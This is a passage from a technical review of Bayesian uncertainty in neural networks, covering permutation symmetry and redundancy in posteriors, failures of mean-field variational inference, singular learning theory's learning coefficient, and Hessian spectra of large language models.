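In *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2026), Rügamer proved that, with unlimited data, the variance of a network's predictions can vanish while the variance of its weights does not. This happens whenever the data identify the function and several weight settings produce it.

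He first considered a ReLU network with one hidden layer and exactly as many neurons as the function needs. Here, he argued, the only remaining freedom is the order of the neurons, so the posterior ends up divided equally among the M! orderings of one solution. If Υ is the covariance matrix of the weights across the solution's M neurons, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\omega_m,\omega_m)=\Upsilon,\qquad \mathrm{Cov}(\omega_m,\omega_{m'})=-\frac{\Upsilon}{M-1}$$

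where ω_m contains all the incoming and outgoing weights of neuron m. Suppose there are two neurons, one with both its weights equal to 1 and the other with both equal to −2. The posterior gives each order a probability of one half. Each weight has a variance of 2.25, and a neuron's two weights are perfectly correlated, because seeing one of them reveals which neuron it belongs to. Yet every draw makes the same predictions.

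With a fixed Gaussian prior, however, the scale of each ReLU neuron remains uncertain, as well as the ordering. The prior makes one scale the most probable, but neither the prior nor more data can rule out the others. In the one-neuron network, even if the data fix the product ab at 1, a prior variance of 1 leaves b with a standard deviation of about 0.48. This adds to the persistent uncertainty that Rügamer described, though the effect may have been small in his simulations, where the variance within a single ordering appeared to vanish.

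When the network has spare neurons, the posterior also covers a continuous range of splits. Rügamer generated data from a network with five inputs and five hidden neurons, then sampled from networks with 5 to 40 neurons, using 64 to 16,384 observations. The shares closely followed the predicted Dirichlet distribution in groups of 2 to 14 copies. With five neurons, the total variance of the weights stayed constant as the data grew, while the average prediction converged to the true function. Individual chains hardly ever reordered the neurons, so a single chain understates the posterior's weight uncertainty.

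Redundancy among neurons matters for methods that estimate importance or uncertainty directly from the weights. One such method penalises changes to important weights while a network learns a second task, to preserve what it learned from the first. In a network with 20 neurons where five would be enough, redundancy inflated the estimated importance of groups of duplicate neurons about sevenfold. Correcting for this reduced the error on the second task.

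### Which covariances survive

The two papers give different rates for how variances and covariances shrink with width. Both can be correct because the papers condition on different things.

| Setting | Variance of a weight | Covariance within a neuron | Covariance between neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear network, whole posterior | Approaches the prior variance | β/M | 0 |
| ReLU network, no spare neurons, all orderings | Constant | Constant | Shrinks like 1/M |
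| ReLU network, fixed groups of copies, near the shortest settings | Shrinks like 1/M | Shrinks like 1/M | 1/M² within a group, 0 otherwise |

In the linear network, large weights with opposite effects can cancel, so each weight can vary about as much as under the prior. In the second row, the covariance measures how much the neurons within one solution differ, and widening the network does not make them more alike. In the third row, a fixed amount of weight is divided among more and more copies, so everything shrinks.

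Correlations are easier to compare than covariances. In both ReLU settings, correlations between weights of the same neuron persist at large widths, while correlations between weights of different neurons fall like 1/M. Under splitting, all the weights of a copy rise and fall with its share, so they are perfectly correlated.

This suggests a compromise between a full covariance and a mean-field approximation, which would model the covariances among each neuron's weights and drop those between neurons. For a layer with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 neurons and one output, this would take about 4 gigabytes instead of 4 terabytes. Neither paper tested such a posterior, and it could be inaccurate. In the case with all orderings, the sum of the neurons' weights is known exactly because the many small negative covariances between neurons cancel the variances. Dropping those covariances gives the sum a variance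 of MΥ. A local approximation around one solution avoids this particular error because it does not cover the other orderings.

Symmetry can also help estimate curvature. In *Exploiting weight-space symmetries for approximating curvature*, Artemev, Xia and colleagues (2026) use the fact that if reordering the neurons leaves the loss unchanged, it only reorders the gradient. One gradient therefore gives the gradients at all the equivalent weight settings, and how they vary across those settings gives a rough estimate of the Hessian. Averaging over the settings also simplifies the estimate's structure. For a 3 × 4 weight matrix, 4 to 32 numbers describe the estimate instead of 144, depending on the symmetries used. Larger sets of symmetries reduce the computation needed but make the estimate less local, because they average over settings further apart.

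On a network with 19,850 weights, Artemev and colleagues compared each estimate's predicted change in the gradient with the actual change. Along the gradient, predictions were no worse without the blocks that link different weight matrices. Those blocks include the links between a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, which Rügamer's analysis would keep. But the gradient tends to point along steep directions. In random directions, all the estimates were much poorer, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is perfect. The test therefore provides little evidence about covariances in flat directions, and Artemev and colleagues left Bayesian inference to future work.

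### How redundancy misleads variational inference

Variational inference fits a posterior by optimisation. It chooses a family of distributions, often the mean-field Gaussians, and finds the member q that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(D\mid w)\big]-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p)$$

The first term measures how well the weights fit the data, and the second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the prior p. The trade-off is the same as in Hinton and van Camp's message length, where a weight takes no bits to encode if its posterior equals its prior.

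In *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* (2018), Trippe and Turner examined a mean-field posterior for a network with 50 hidden neurons, trained on Boston house prices. For 39 of the neurons, the posterior for the outgoing weight was concentrated near zero, and the posteriors for all the incoming weights had returned to the prior. They called this overpruning.

The objective encourages pinning a neuron's outgoing weight at zero because the neuron then has no effect, so its incoming weights can return to the prior, where they add no bits. Each neuron here has 13 incoming weights and one outgoing weight. With a prior variance of 1, narrowing a weight to a standard deviation of 0.1 takes about 2.6 bits, not counting any shift in its mean. Pinning only the outgoing weight therefore takes about 2.6 bits, while keeping all 14 weights that precise would take about 36. The exact posterior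 avoids this trade-off because the weights can remain uncertain in combinations that preserve the fit.

A poor optimiser could have produced the same pattern. To test this, Trippe and Turner generated data from a network of the same size and started the mean-field posterior at the true weights. Training still pruned many neurons, though fewer with more data. With only a few observations, the posterior over most outgoing weights should be wide rather than concentrated at zero.

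They also compared three families of increasing flexibility, each containing the one before. The table gives the average test log-likelihood, where higher is better.

| Dataset | Same fixed variances throughout training | Mean-field, learned variances | Full covariance within each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | −2.54 | −2.62 | −2.89 |
| Concrete strength | −3.07 | −3.00 | −3.24 |
| Energy use | −0.58 | −0.57 | −1.16 |
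| Yacht resistance | −0.70 | −1.00 | −2.26 |

The full-covariance family, the most flexible, did worst on all four, even though it can always achieve at least as good a value of the objective as the others. Two limitations weaken this evidence against modelling covariances. Trippe and Turner could not use the same technique for reducing gradient noise with this family, so it may have been harder to train. The family also omits covariances between layers, including those between a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights.

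Besides pruning, redundancy can cause harm by making the predictive variance of a mean-field posterior too large. Consider a model with M interchangeable weights, f(x) = x(w₁ + … + w_M)/√M, a prior variance of 1 for each weight, and one observation at x = 1 with noise variance 0.01. The exact predictive variance at x = 1 is 0.0099 for every M. The best mean-field posterior gives 0.0196 for M = 2, 0.5 for M = 100 and 0.99 for M = 10,000, which is almost the prior value of 1. The observation determines only one direction in weight space, and when M is large, each weight contributes so little to that direction that narrowing the distribution of a single weight hardly improves the fit. The mean prediction is still correct in this model.

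In networks with hidden layers, the average prediction can also be wrong. Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, proved that the predictions of the best mean-field posterior converge to those of the prior as the network gets wider, whatever the data. The theorem covers networks of any depth with Gaussian noise and an odd activation function (φ(−t) = −φ(t)), such as tanh. The exact posterior's predictions instead converge to those of a Gaussian process conditioned on the data.

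The linear network shows why, if its output is divided by √M to keep the spread of the prior's predictions constant as the width M grows. With independent weights, its average output at x = 1 is the sum of the products of the weights' means, divided by √M. The divergence from the prior, K, is at least half the sum of the squared means, so the average output can be at most K/√M. K cannot grow with the width, because the best posterior must do at least as well as the prior, whose divergence is zero, and so K can be no larger than the improvement in fit. With one observation of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, that improvement is at most 100. The average output is then at most 100/√M, which tends to zero as M grows, even though the observation is 1.

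The bound is loose, since in this example it falls to 0.01 only with 100 million neurons. Coker and colleagues acknowledged that their bounds are too loose for networks of ordinary size, but in their experiments the effect appeared at much smaller widths than the bounds require. They fitted networks with one hidden layer to two observations, −1 and +1. Above a width of about 1,000, the average prediction was within about 0.01 of the prior's.

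The theorem does not extend to ReLU networks. Coker and colleagues gave a counterexample, although they also found that mean-field ReLU networks can underfit. Other researchers had shown that mean-field posteriors with good predictions exist for deep networks. In the cases the theorem covers, the optimum of the variational objective is not one of these posteriors when the network is wide enough.

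### Allowing for the order of the neurons

One remedy is to account for the symmetries. Kobialka and colleagues list several attempts to do this. In one, from 2021, Richard Kurle and colleagues proposed removing the freedom to reorder neurons by adding skip connections, which carry a layer's input past that layer.

Two later papers, both described in Ryum and Kang's *Width Can Connect Posterior Means Without Connecting Bayesian Predictions* (2026), studied neuron reordering in variational posteriors. Gelberg and colleagues (2024) attributed some failures of variational inference to symmetry and proposed posteriors that do not change when the neurons are reordered. Rossi, Singh and Hannagan (2023) trained pairs of mean-field posteriors from different random starts and moved gradually from one to the other. The predictions averaged over the posterior became much worse along the way. The rise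 in loss almost disappeared after they reordered one network's neurons to match the other's, so much of the apparent distance between the posteriors came from how the neurons were ordered.

Ryum and Kang asked whether greater width could replace the reordering. They trained ResNet20 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 at up to 32 times the normal width. Along the path between each pair of posteriors, they compared the single network at the posterior mean with the averaged predictions of 128 networks drawn around that mean. Widening greatly reduced the rise in loss for the mean network, but the rise for the averaged predictions remained large.

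This happens because each layer's weights halfway along the path are the average of two nearly unrelated matrices. Each matrix responds to only about half of its input's squared size, and averaging the two unrelated outputs halves the squared size again. The signal's squared size is then about a quarter of its usual value, while the random variation in the weights adds as much noise as before. Shrinking the weights' standard deviations along the path, down to half at the midpoint, removed most of the rise. So a flat path between two posterior means does not guarantee that networks sampled around it work equally well.

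Ryum and Kang's control runs also raise a doubt about what the learned variances mean. In the wide networks, nearly all the hidden-layer weights had a standard deviation of about 0.026. In two runs at 16 times the normal width, they found almost the same value when they updated the standard deviations using only the divergence from the prior, without the data. That term alone would eventually bring the standard deviations to the prior's 0.1, so 0.026 mostly reflects the starting point, the learning rate and the length of training. Ranking these weights by variance would therefore reveal almost nothing about which ones the data had determined.

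### The reply from sampling

Kobialka and colleagues replied that redundancy alone does not stop a posterior from reflecting the data. They found no such failure in their sampled posteriors, even where the distributions of single weights resembled the prior. This agrees with Coker and colleagues' theory, in which the exact posterior of a wide network reflects the data. The failure comes from combining redundancy with an approximation that cannot represent the dependence between weights.

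Predictions are better evidence for this than plots of the weights. The table compares methods on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet with 76,106 weights, and on a small regression task. For the regression task, the Laplace column uses a posterior over the last layer only.

| Measure | Laplace | Mean-field | Ensemble of ten networks | Sampling, ten chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 accuracy | 78.5% | 71.3% | 82.2% | 82.7% |
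| CIFAR-10 log predictive density | −1.67 | −0.84 | −0.53 | −0.51 |
| Error on concrete strength | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sampling clearly outperforms the mean-field posterior, but it outperforms an ordinary ensemble only slightly on CIFAR-10. The comparison also keeps network width fixed, so it does not test whether sampling avoids the decline that Coker and colleagues found as networks get wider.

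Rügamer's simulations come closer to such a test, although his widest network had only 40 neurons. With 64 observations, widening the network from 5 to 40 neurons raised the error of the sampled predictions from 0.22 to 0.30, while an ensemble's error fell slightly. With 2,048 observations, the error of the sampled predictions was 0.20 at both widths. A wide network's prior can therefore harm its predictions when data are scarce, even with sampling, but the larger dataset removed the harm in these simulations.

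## The view that curvature is the wrong measure of degeneracy

Effective dimensionality, the Laplace approximation and the projected posterior measure flatness by curvature, using the Hessian or the GGN. Supporters of singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed from about 2001, object that the loss around a trained network often has no adequate quadratic approximation. In those cases, the posterior is not Gaussian however much data there is, and counting the Hessian's eigenvalues gives the wrong number of determined directions.

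### Where the quadratic approximation fails

Statisticians call a model regular if different weights always give different predictions and the Fisher information matrix has no zero eigenvalues. This matrix measures how strongly small changes to the weights alter the predicted distribution. At weights that reproduce the true distribution, it equals the Hessian of the expected loss, which is the average loss over data from that distribution. Around the best weights of a regular model, the expected loss forms a quadratic bowl. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates around these weights and converges to a Gaussian, so the Laplace approximation becomes exact.

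A model that fails either condition is singular. Neural networks fail both, because of symmetries and spare neurons. Some failures are harmless. For example, deleting a weight that never affects the output may leave a regular model. The difficult cases arise where families of equivalent weight settings cross.

The smallest example is the model f(x) = w₁w₂x when the true function is zero. With a noise variance of 1 and inputs whose mean square is 1, the excess loss (the expected loss minus its minimum) is (w₁w₂)²/2. It is zero wherever either weight is zero, so the best settings are the two axes. At the origin, all the second derivatives are zero, so the Laplace posterior there is the same as the prior, however many observations there are.

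The exact posterior instead concentrates around the cross, a shape that no Gaussian has. Suppose each weight has a prior variance of 1, and the best-fitting slope for 100 observations at x = 1 or x = −1 is exactly zero. Each weight then has a posterior variance of 0.32, while the Laplace approximation gives 1. The curvature count also changes along the cross, since the Hessian has one non-zero eigenvalue at (1, 0) but none at the origin. *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, an online introduction to the theory, calls a count of zero effective dimensions "ridiculous" in such a case, because the loss is not zero everywhere.

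### Measuring degeneracy by volume

Singular learning theory measures degeneracy by volume instead. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings near a minimum whose excess loss is below ε. Watanabe showed that, as ε shrinks to zero,

$$V(\varepsilon)\approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\Big(\log\frac1\varepsilon\Big)^{m-1}$$

where c is a constant. The exponent λ, which in this section no longer stands for an eigenvalue, is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, applied the formula to the neighbourhood of a single minimum. They interpreted λ as roughly the number of extra bits it takes to specify the weights when one halves an already small tolerated loss.

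In a regular model with d weights, the width of the bowl is proportional to √ε in every direction, so the volume is proportional to ε^(d/2) and λ = d/2. A weight that never affects the output adds nothing to λ. For the product w₁w₂, the table gives the fraction of the square with both weights between −1 and 1 where the loss is below ε, ignoring constant factors in the loss.

| Tolerated loss, ε | Two determined weights, w₁² + w₂² | Product, (w₁w₂)² | One determined and one free weight, w₁² |
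|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.0079 | 0.33 | 0.1 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.000079 | 0.056 | 0.01 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.00000079 | 0.0079 | 0.001 |

The fraction for the product is √ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)), so its learning coefficient is 1/2 and its multiplicity is 2. A regular model with two weights has a learning coefficient of 1. In a regular model, half the Hessian's rank equals the learning coefficient, but for the product it is 0 at the origin.

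The same result follows from a rule in Ferry, Monod and Yano (2026), *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation*. When a loss is the product of two factors that depend on separate weights, its coefficient is the smaller of the two factors' coefficients, and if those are equal, the factors' multiplicities add. Here w₁² and w₂² each have a coefficient of 1/2 and a multiplicity of 1.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave further examples in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*. The local learning coefficient is 1/2 for w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ and 1/4 for w₁²w₂⁴. Both functions have a zero Hessian at the origin, so the Hessian's rank cannot distinguish them from each other or from a function that is zero everywhere, whose coefficient is 0. Conversely, multiplying w₁² by a positive constant changes the curvature but leaves the coefficient at 1/2.

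The coefficient avoids the rescaling objection to effective dimensionality because, as Lau and colleagues proved, smooth, invertible changes of coordinates leave it unchanged. In the one-neuron network a·max(bx, 0), it is 1/2 at all settings of a and b that compute the same function, however sharp the minimum is.

The definition uses the expected loss, so it counts a direction as degenerate if moving along it changes predictions only on inputs the source never produces, but not if the direction is flat only because the training set is small. A low learning coefficient therefore does not imply confident predictions on unfamiliar inputs. For example, if every input to the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ were (1, 1), the learning coefficient would be 1/2, but the predictive variance at (1, −1) would still be 2.

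### The free-energy formula

The learning coefficient also determines how the evidence, which MacKay used to choose the prior precision, changes with the number of observations n. The free energy Fₙ is the negative logarithm of the evidence. Watanabe's formula is

$$F_n=nL_n(w_0)+\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n+O_p(1)$$

where Lₙ(w₀) is the average training loss at the best weights and the last term stays bounded as n grows. In a regular model, λ log n becomes (d/2) log n, the complexity penalty in the Bayesian information criterion, a standard tool for choosing between models. The coefficient also governs prediction. Ferry and colleagues quote Watanabe's result that the expected error of Bayesian predictions, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution, is about λ/n.

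For the model w₁w₂x, the free energy has an exact form if the best-fitting slope in the data is zero. In that case, the penalty added to the training loss is 1.4 after 100 observations and 5.1 after a million. Two regular weights would have penalties of 4.6 and 13.8, while the Laplace approximation at the origin gives zero at both sample sizes.

The formula also implies that the posterior can move abruptly from one region of weight space to another as observations accumulate. Suppose the first region has a learning coefficient 10 lower than the second but a loss 0.01 higher per observation. If the bounded terms are equal, the first region has the lower free energy, and so most of the posterior, until there are about 9,100 observations. Before then, the MAP estimate may already be in the second region, because it depends on density, not volume. A Laplace approximation there would describe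 a region that contains little of the posterior.

### Bounds from the Hessian's rank

Curvature still limits the learning coefficient. If the Hessian of the expected loss has rank r at a minimum and the network has d weights, the local coefficient satisfies

$$\frac r2\;\le\;\lambda\;\le\;\frac r2+\frac{d-r}{4}$$

The lower bound holds because the excess loss confines each of the r curved directions to a width proportional to √ε, and higher-order terms cannot remove this constraint. The upper bound comes from a box around the minimum with sides proportional to ε^(1/2) along the curved directions and ε^(1/4) along the flat ones. Within the flat directions, the loss begins at fourth order or higher, because a leading cubic term would take it below its minimum on one side. Every term in the loss is therefore at most of order ε inside the box. V(ε) must then be at least of the same order as the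 box's volume, whose exponent is the upper bound.

In the example, r = 0 at the origin, so the coefficient must lie between 0 and 1/2. Its true value is 1/2, the top of that range. At (1, 0), r = 1 and the range is 1/2 to 3/4. The true value is again 1/2, which is now the bottom of the range.

As data accumulate, effective dimensionality tends to the rank r, so half of it approaches the lower bound on the coefficient. With enough data, the curvature count can therefore be too low but not too high. A flat direction adds at most half as much to the coefficient as a curved one, but a large network can have so many flat directions that the range is still wide. With 28 million weights and a rank of 500,000, the coefficient could be anywhere from 250,000 to about 7.1 million.

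### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Researchers know exact coefficients for only a few kinds of model. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, gave the first algorithm that always finds the exact value for a polynomial loss in two weights. For larger networks, Lau and colleagues estimate the coefficient by sampling weights near the trained network w* from

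$$p(w)\propto\exp\Big(-n\beta L_n(w)-\frac\gamma2\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\Big)$$

and measuring how far the loss rises on average:

$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)]-L_n(w^*)\big)$$

The number β makes the distribution wider than the posterior, and its theoretically recommended value is 1/log n. The number γ keeps the samples close to w*. If γ is small, a direction with a quadratic loss adds 1/2 to the estimate whatever its curvature, one with a fourth-power loss adds 1/4, and a completely flat one adds nothing. The sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), takes ordinary training steps on small batches of data, with added random noise and a pull back towards w*.

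When γ is large, the estimate depends on curvature again. If the loss is exactly quadratic, a direction with curvature h adds

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{n\beta h}{n\beta h+\gamma}$$

which is half its contribution to effective dimensionality, with γ in the role of the prior precision. The practical difference between the two measures is therefore smaller than the theoretical one.

Lau and colleagues checked the estimator on deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices together without any nonlinearity and have known coefficients. The product w₁w₂ is the smallest such network. Their estimates closely tracked the true values in networks of up to 100 million weights. But they had to adjust the sampler for each range of sizes, and some runs diverged. The estimate is too low if the steps are too small or too few, and the sampler becomes unstable if they are too large. The estimate can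 be negative if the sampler finds weights with a lower loss than the starting point.

Later work has not removed this sensitivity. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) used a γ of 5 in one experiment and 1 in another, with step sizes that differed sixfold. *From Global to Local* (2025) compared five samplers on models with up to about 100 million weights and found that a version of SGLD that adapts its steps to each weight was the most accurate. Ferry and colleagues attributed part of the problem to finite data. Estimators that combine several values of β assume that the average loss varies linearly with 1/β, which is only approximately true, so the group proposed fitting a quadratic instead.

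Comparisons between similar networks are safer than absolute values. When Lau and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum, the estimated coefficient fell and test accuracy rose. But a low coefficient does not necessarily mean a simple function. Joar Skalse objected in 2023 that this explanation of simplicity is circular, and Lau and colleagues accepted the point and gave an example. In the model w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), which has the single weight w, the coefficient is 1/2 when the true function is f₁ and 1/16 when it is f₂, even if f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table.

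### Stages in the training of transformers

Hoogland and colleagues tracked the estimated coefficient while training a small two-layer transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with about 3 million weights. They divided training into stages at the points where the estimate levelled off, then looked for changes in what the network could do.

| Training steps | Change in test loss | Change in estimated coefficient | What the network learned |
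|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which token (word or word fragment) tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common longer sequences |
| 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.6 | Looking back at the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.6 | Continuing sequences that appeared earlier in the text |
| 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.8 | No significant change found |

The first four stages appeared in all five training runs with different random seeds. A second transformer learned to fit linear relationships from examples in its input. Its coefficient fell by about 56 over two later stages while its test loss still improved slightly, so a network can become more degenerate without becoming less accurate.

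In the second transformer, the curvature measures began to fall at about step 20,000, while the estimated coefficient was still rising. The curvature measures also did not show the clear boundaries between stages. The two kinds of measure therefore contain different information. But Hoogland and colleagues used the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalues, which mostly reflect the steepest directions. They did not test effective dimensionality, which is the closer alternative to the coefficient.

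The theory defines the coefficient only at a minimum, and a network that is still training is not at one. Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates by using a large γ, but they could not explain theoretically why this worked. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, notes that the evidence is largely retrospective. After training, researchers have matched changes in the coefficient to known events, but nobody has yet predicted a transition.

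### Compressibility of language models

Hinton and van Camp measured a network by the number of bits needed to describe its weights. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, extended this approach to singular models. They proved that, if the model can represent the true distribution, some code can describe both the model and n data points with a length that exceeds that of a code based on the true distribution by λ log n − (m − 1) log log n, up to a bounded term. A more degenerate model therefore takes fewer bits to describe.

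They then compared estimated coefficients with compressibility in language models from the Pythia family, with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. For each saved stage of training, they measured how coarsely they could round the weights before the loss rose by 0.5. Models with higher coefficients needed finer rounding, and a straight line explained 98% of the variation over a range of stages.

This result is less decisive than the close fit suggests. Both quantities rose during training, so they would be correlated even without a direct connection, and plotting compressibility against training time gave similar curves. The numbers also don't match the theory, which predicts about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits per weight. The estimates of λ were only in the hundreds, which at the tolerance used gives less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per weight, far too little for any rounding scheme.

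The estimates are probably too low. Urdshals and colleagues listed the estimates' small size as a problem and said the theoretically justified β was unusable at this scale. Their γ of 300 and nβ of 30 are probably part of the cause. With a quadratic loss, those settings reduce the contribution of a direction with curvature 0.1 from 0.5 to 0.005. Rounding also treats each weight separately, which takes extra bits, as in Hinton and van Camp's code.

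### When a quadratic approximation still predicts well

Supporters of the Laplace approximation can reply that they need good predictions from a finite dataset, not the right posterior shape in the limit. The product model partly supports this reply. The table again uses 100 observations at x = 1 or x = −1, with the same prior and noise, and varies the best-fitting slope.

| Best-fitting slope | Exact predictive variance at x = 1 | Linearised Laplace |
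|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0068 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.0083 | 0.0095 |
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0099 |

When the slope is zero, the MAP estimate is the origin, where the Jacobian is zero, so the linearised network has no predictive variance at any input. Sampling from the Laplace posterior and running the original network would give a variance of 1, also badly wrong. But when the slope is 0.1, a typical error for 100 observations of a function that is really zero, the linearised Laplace variance is only about 15% too high. The MAP estimate is exactly the origin only if the slope is within 0.01 of zero, which has a probability of about 8%.

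It is not known how often this failure occurs in real networks. A spare neuron a·tanh(bx) with small weights behaves like abx, so a wide network may contain many copies of the example. Weight decay can pull both weights of such a neuron to zero, where linearised Laplace assigns no uncertainty to its output. In the tests on celebrity faces, though, linearised Laplace detected unfamiliar faces better than an ensemble of ten networks, so it was still useful despite any such failures.

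With limited data, the curvature count can be the better guide. Suppose a direction has a curvature of one millionth per observation and the prior precision is 1. After 1,000 observations, its precision has risen only from 1 to 1.001, so the data have barely constrained it. Effective dimensionality counts it as 0.001 of a direction, while the learning coefficient includes the full 1/2. Lau and colleagues mention the learning capacity, which other researchers proposed in 2023, as a version of the coefficient for finite datasets.

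### From a coefficient to a choice of weights

The learning coefficient is a single number for a whole neighbourhood, so we cannot tell from it which weights or directions should have a covariance. George Wang and colleagues have adapted it to subsets of weights, such as one attention head (a component that selects which earlier tokens to use), by varying those weights and holding the rest fixed.

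The learning coefficient of a subset of weights depends on the values of the frozen weights. In the product model, if w₂ is frozen at 0, w₁ has no effect and its coefficient is 0. If w₂ is frozen at 0.3, the coefficient of w₁ is 1/2. Ferry and colleagues proved a similar result for low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common fine-tuning method that freezes a large network and adds the product of two thin matrices to some of its weight matrices. The learning coefficient of the added weights depends on which changes the surrounding network can turn into different outputs, and in their experiments this varied strongly between layers.

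Ferry and colleagues describe the choice of layers to adapt as an open question. Choosing which weights to include in a posterior is harder, because the coefficient measures how much the data constrain the weights, while the uncertainty at a new input depends on the freedom that remains and on the Jacobian at that input. In the product model, freezing w₂ at 0 removes all predictive variance, even though w₁ keeps its full prior variance.

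## How flat large trained models are and how much their weights store

Most of the networks tested so far were image classifiers or small regression models, and many had more weights than training examples. Large language models have billions of weights but train on trillions of tokens, so the argument that having too few observations leaves many directions flat may not apply to them.

### When the rank bound guarantees flat directions

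The rank bound guarantees a kernel only if the weights outnumber the rows of the stacked Jacobian. In language-model pretraining, the Jacobian has one row per vocabulary entry for every training token. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, mention a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 tokens per weight. They put the ratio for current language models at 100 or more tokens per weight. Even with only one row per token, as in the loss-projected posterior, the rows far outnumber the weights.

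Suppose instead that someone fine-tunes the same model on 1,000 questions, and the loss depends only on the scores of four possible answers to each. The Jacobian then has 4,000 rows, so all but 4,000 of the 8 billion dimensions lie in the kernel.

If the examples are passages of text, the number of rows can far exceed the rank. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a thousand passages of 500 tokens give 50 billion rows, more than the number of weights. The network computes all 100,000 outputs for a token by multiplying a much shorter list of numbers, say 4,096, by a final matrix. The earlier weights can change the outputs only through those 4,096 numbers, so they contribute a rank of at most 500,000 × 4,096, about 2 billion. The final matrix has 0.4 billion weights, so it can add at most 0.4 billion to the rank. At least 5.5 billion dimensions are therefore still flat.

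Fine-tuning experiments are consistent with this. In 2021, Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues fine-tuned a language model by adjusting only 200 numbers, each of which moved the weights along a random direction, and reached 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning on one task (cited in Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026, *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*). A random 200-dimensional slice of the weight space will usually miss a set of good solutions unless that set has at most about 200 fewer dimensions than the whole space.

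After pretraining, any flatness has to come from symmetry, inactive units or similarities between the inputs. Exact symmetry contributes little. In a transformer, each attention head's value and output matrices affect the function only through their product, so multiplying one by an invertible matrix and the other by its inverse leaves the function unchanged. With 64 units per head, each head has 64² = 4,096 flat directions. A model with 12 layers of 16 heads and 168 million weights has about 790,000 such directions, or 0.5% of its dimensions.

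### From a bulk at zero to a long tail

Levent Sagun and colleagues (2017) computed the Hessian eigenvalues of small networks exactly, and Behrooz Ghorbani and colleagues (2019) estimated them for larger image classifiers. These and similar studies found a few large eigenvalues, roughly one per class, and a "bulk" of eigenvalues close to zero. Wang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Position*, cite such results to argue that good networks occupy a thin, structured part of weight space.

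For larger models, researchers use the Lanczos algorithm, which needs one multiplication by the Hessian per step. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that after m steps, the algorithm can resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest. The table applies this rule to three measurements of language models.

| Model | Weights | Lanczos steps | Smallest resolvable eigenvalue, as a fraction of the largest |
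|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek model | 70 billion | About 10 | 1/100 |
| OpenAI open-weight model | 120 billion | 10 | 1/100 |
| Small transformer | 168 million | 1,200 | 1/1,440,000 |

The first measurement comes from *HessFormer* (2025) and the second from *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026). With ten steps, all directions less than about a hundredth as steep as the steepest one merge into a single mass near zero, so these measurements cannot distinguish a truly flat bulk from a long tail of small eigenvalues.

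At the steep end, the 120-billion-weight model had large negative eigenvalues on the text that Granziol and Juarev used, so its weights were not at a minimum of the loss on that text. A Laplace approximation at those weights would have to use the GGN. Granziol and Juarev called the result only indicative because they did not know the details of the model's training or data.

Meterez and colleagues trained the small transformer themselves, on 3 billion tokens with a vocabulary of 8,192. Storing the Lanczos vectors took about 750 gigabytes. Storing the same number of vectors for a 120-billion-weight model would take more than 500 terabytes, which helps explain why nobody has done it.

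They found no large bulk of eigenvalues at zero in the range they could resolve. In most of their runs, the spectrum began with a group of steep directions, about as many as there were tokens in the vocabulary and mostly in the final layer. A long tail followed, in which the GGN's eigenvalues were almost inversely proportional to their rank, falling about eightyfold from the 100,000th to the 10-millionth. The tail had the same shape at all three batch sizes they tried, and its eigenvectors were spread across all layer types, roughly in proportion to the number of weights in each.

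The posterior depends on the curvature of the total loss, which is the average curvature per token multiplied by the number of tokens. With 3 billion tokens and a prior precision of 1,000, a direction counts as at least half determined if its average curvature exceeds about 3 × 10⁻⁷. A direction can therefore look nearly flat in a plot of the average loss and still be well determined. Meterez and colleagues trained without weight decay, so their training doesn't imply a particular prior precision.

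With a tail of this shape, the flatter directions can also contribute most of the effective dimensionality. Suppose eigenvalues are inversely proportional to rank across all 168 million directions, and the prior precision equals the millionth-largest eigenvalue. The effective dimensionality is then about 5.1 million, of which the steepest million directions contribute only 0.7 million. An estimate from about 100 of the largest eigenvalues, like those of Maddox and colleagues, would miss almost all of the total. But this calculation extends the tail well beyond the range in which Meterez and colleagues measured its shape, and the smallest eigenvalues may decrease faster.

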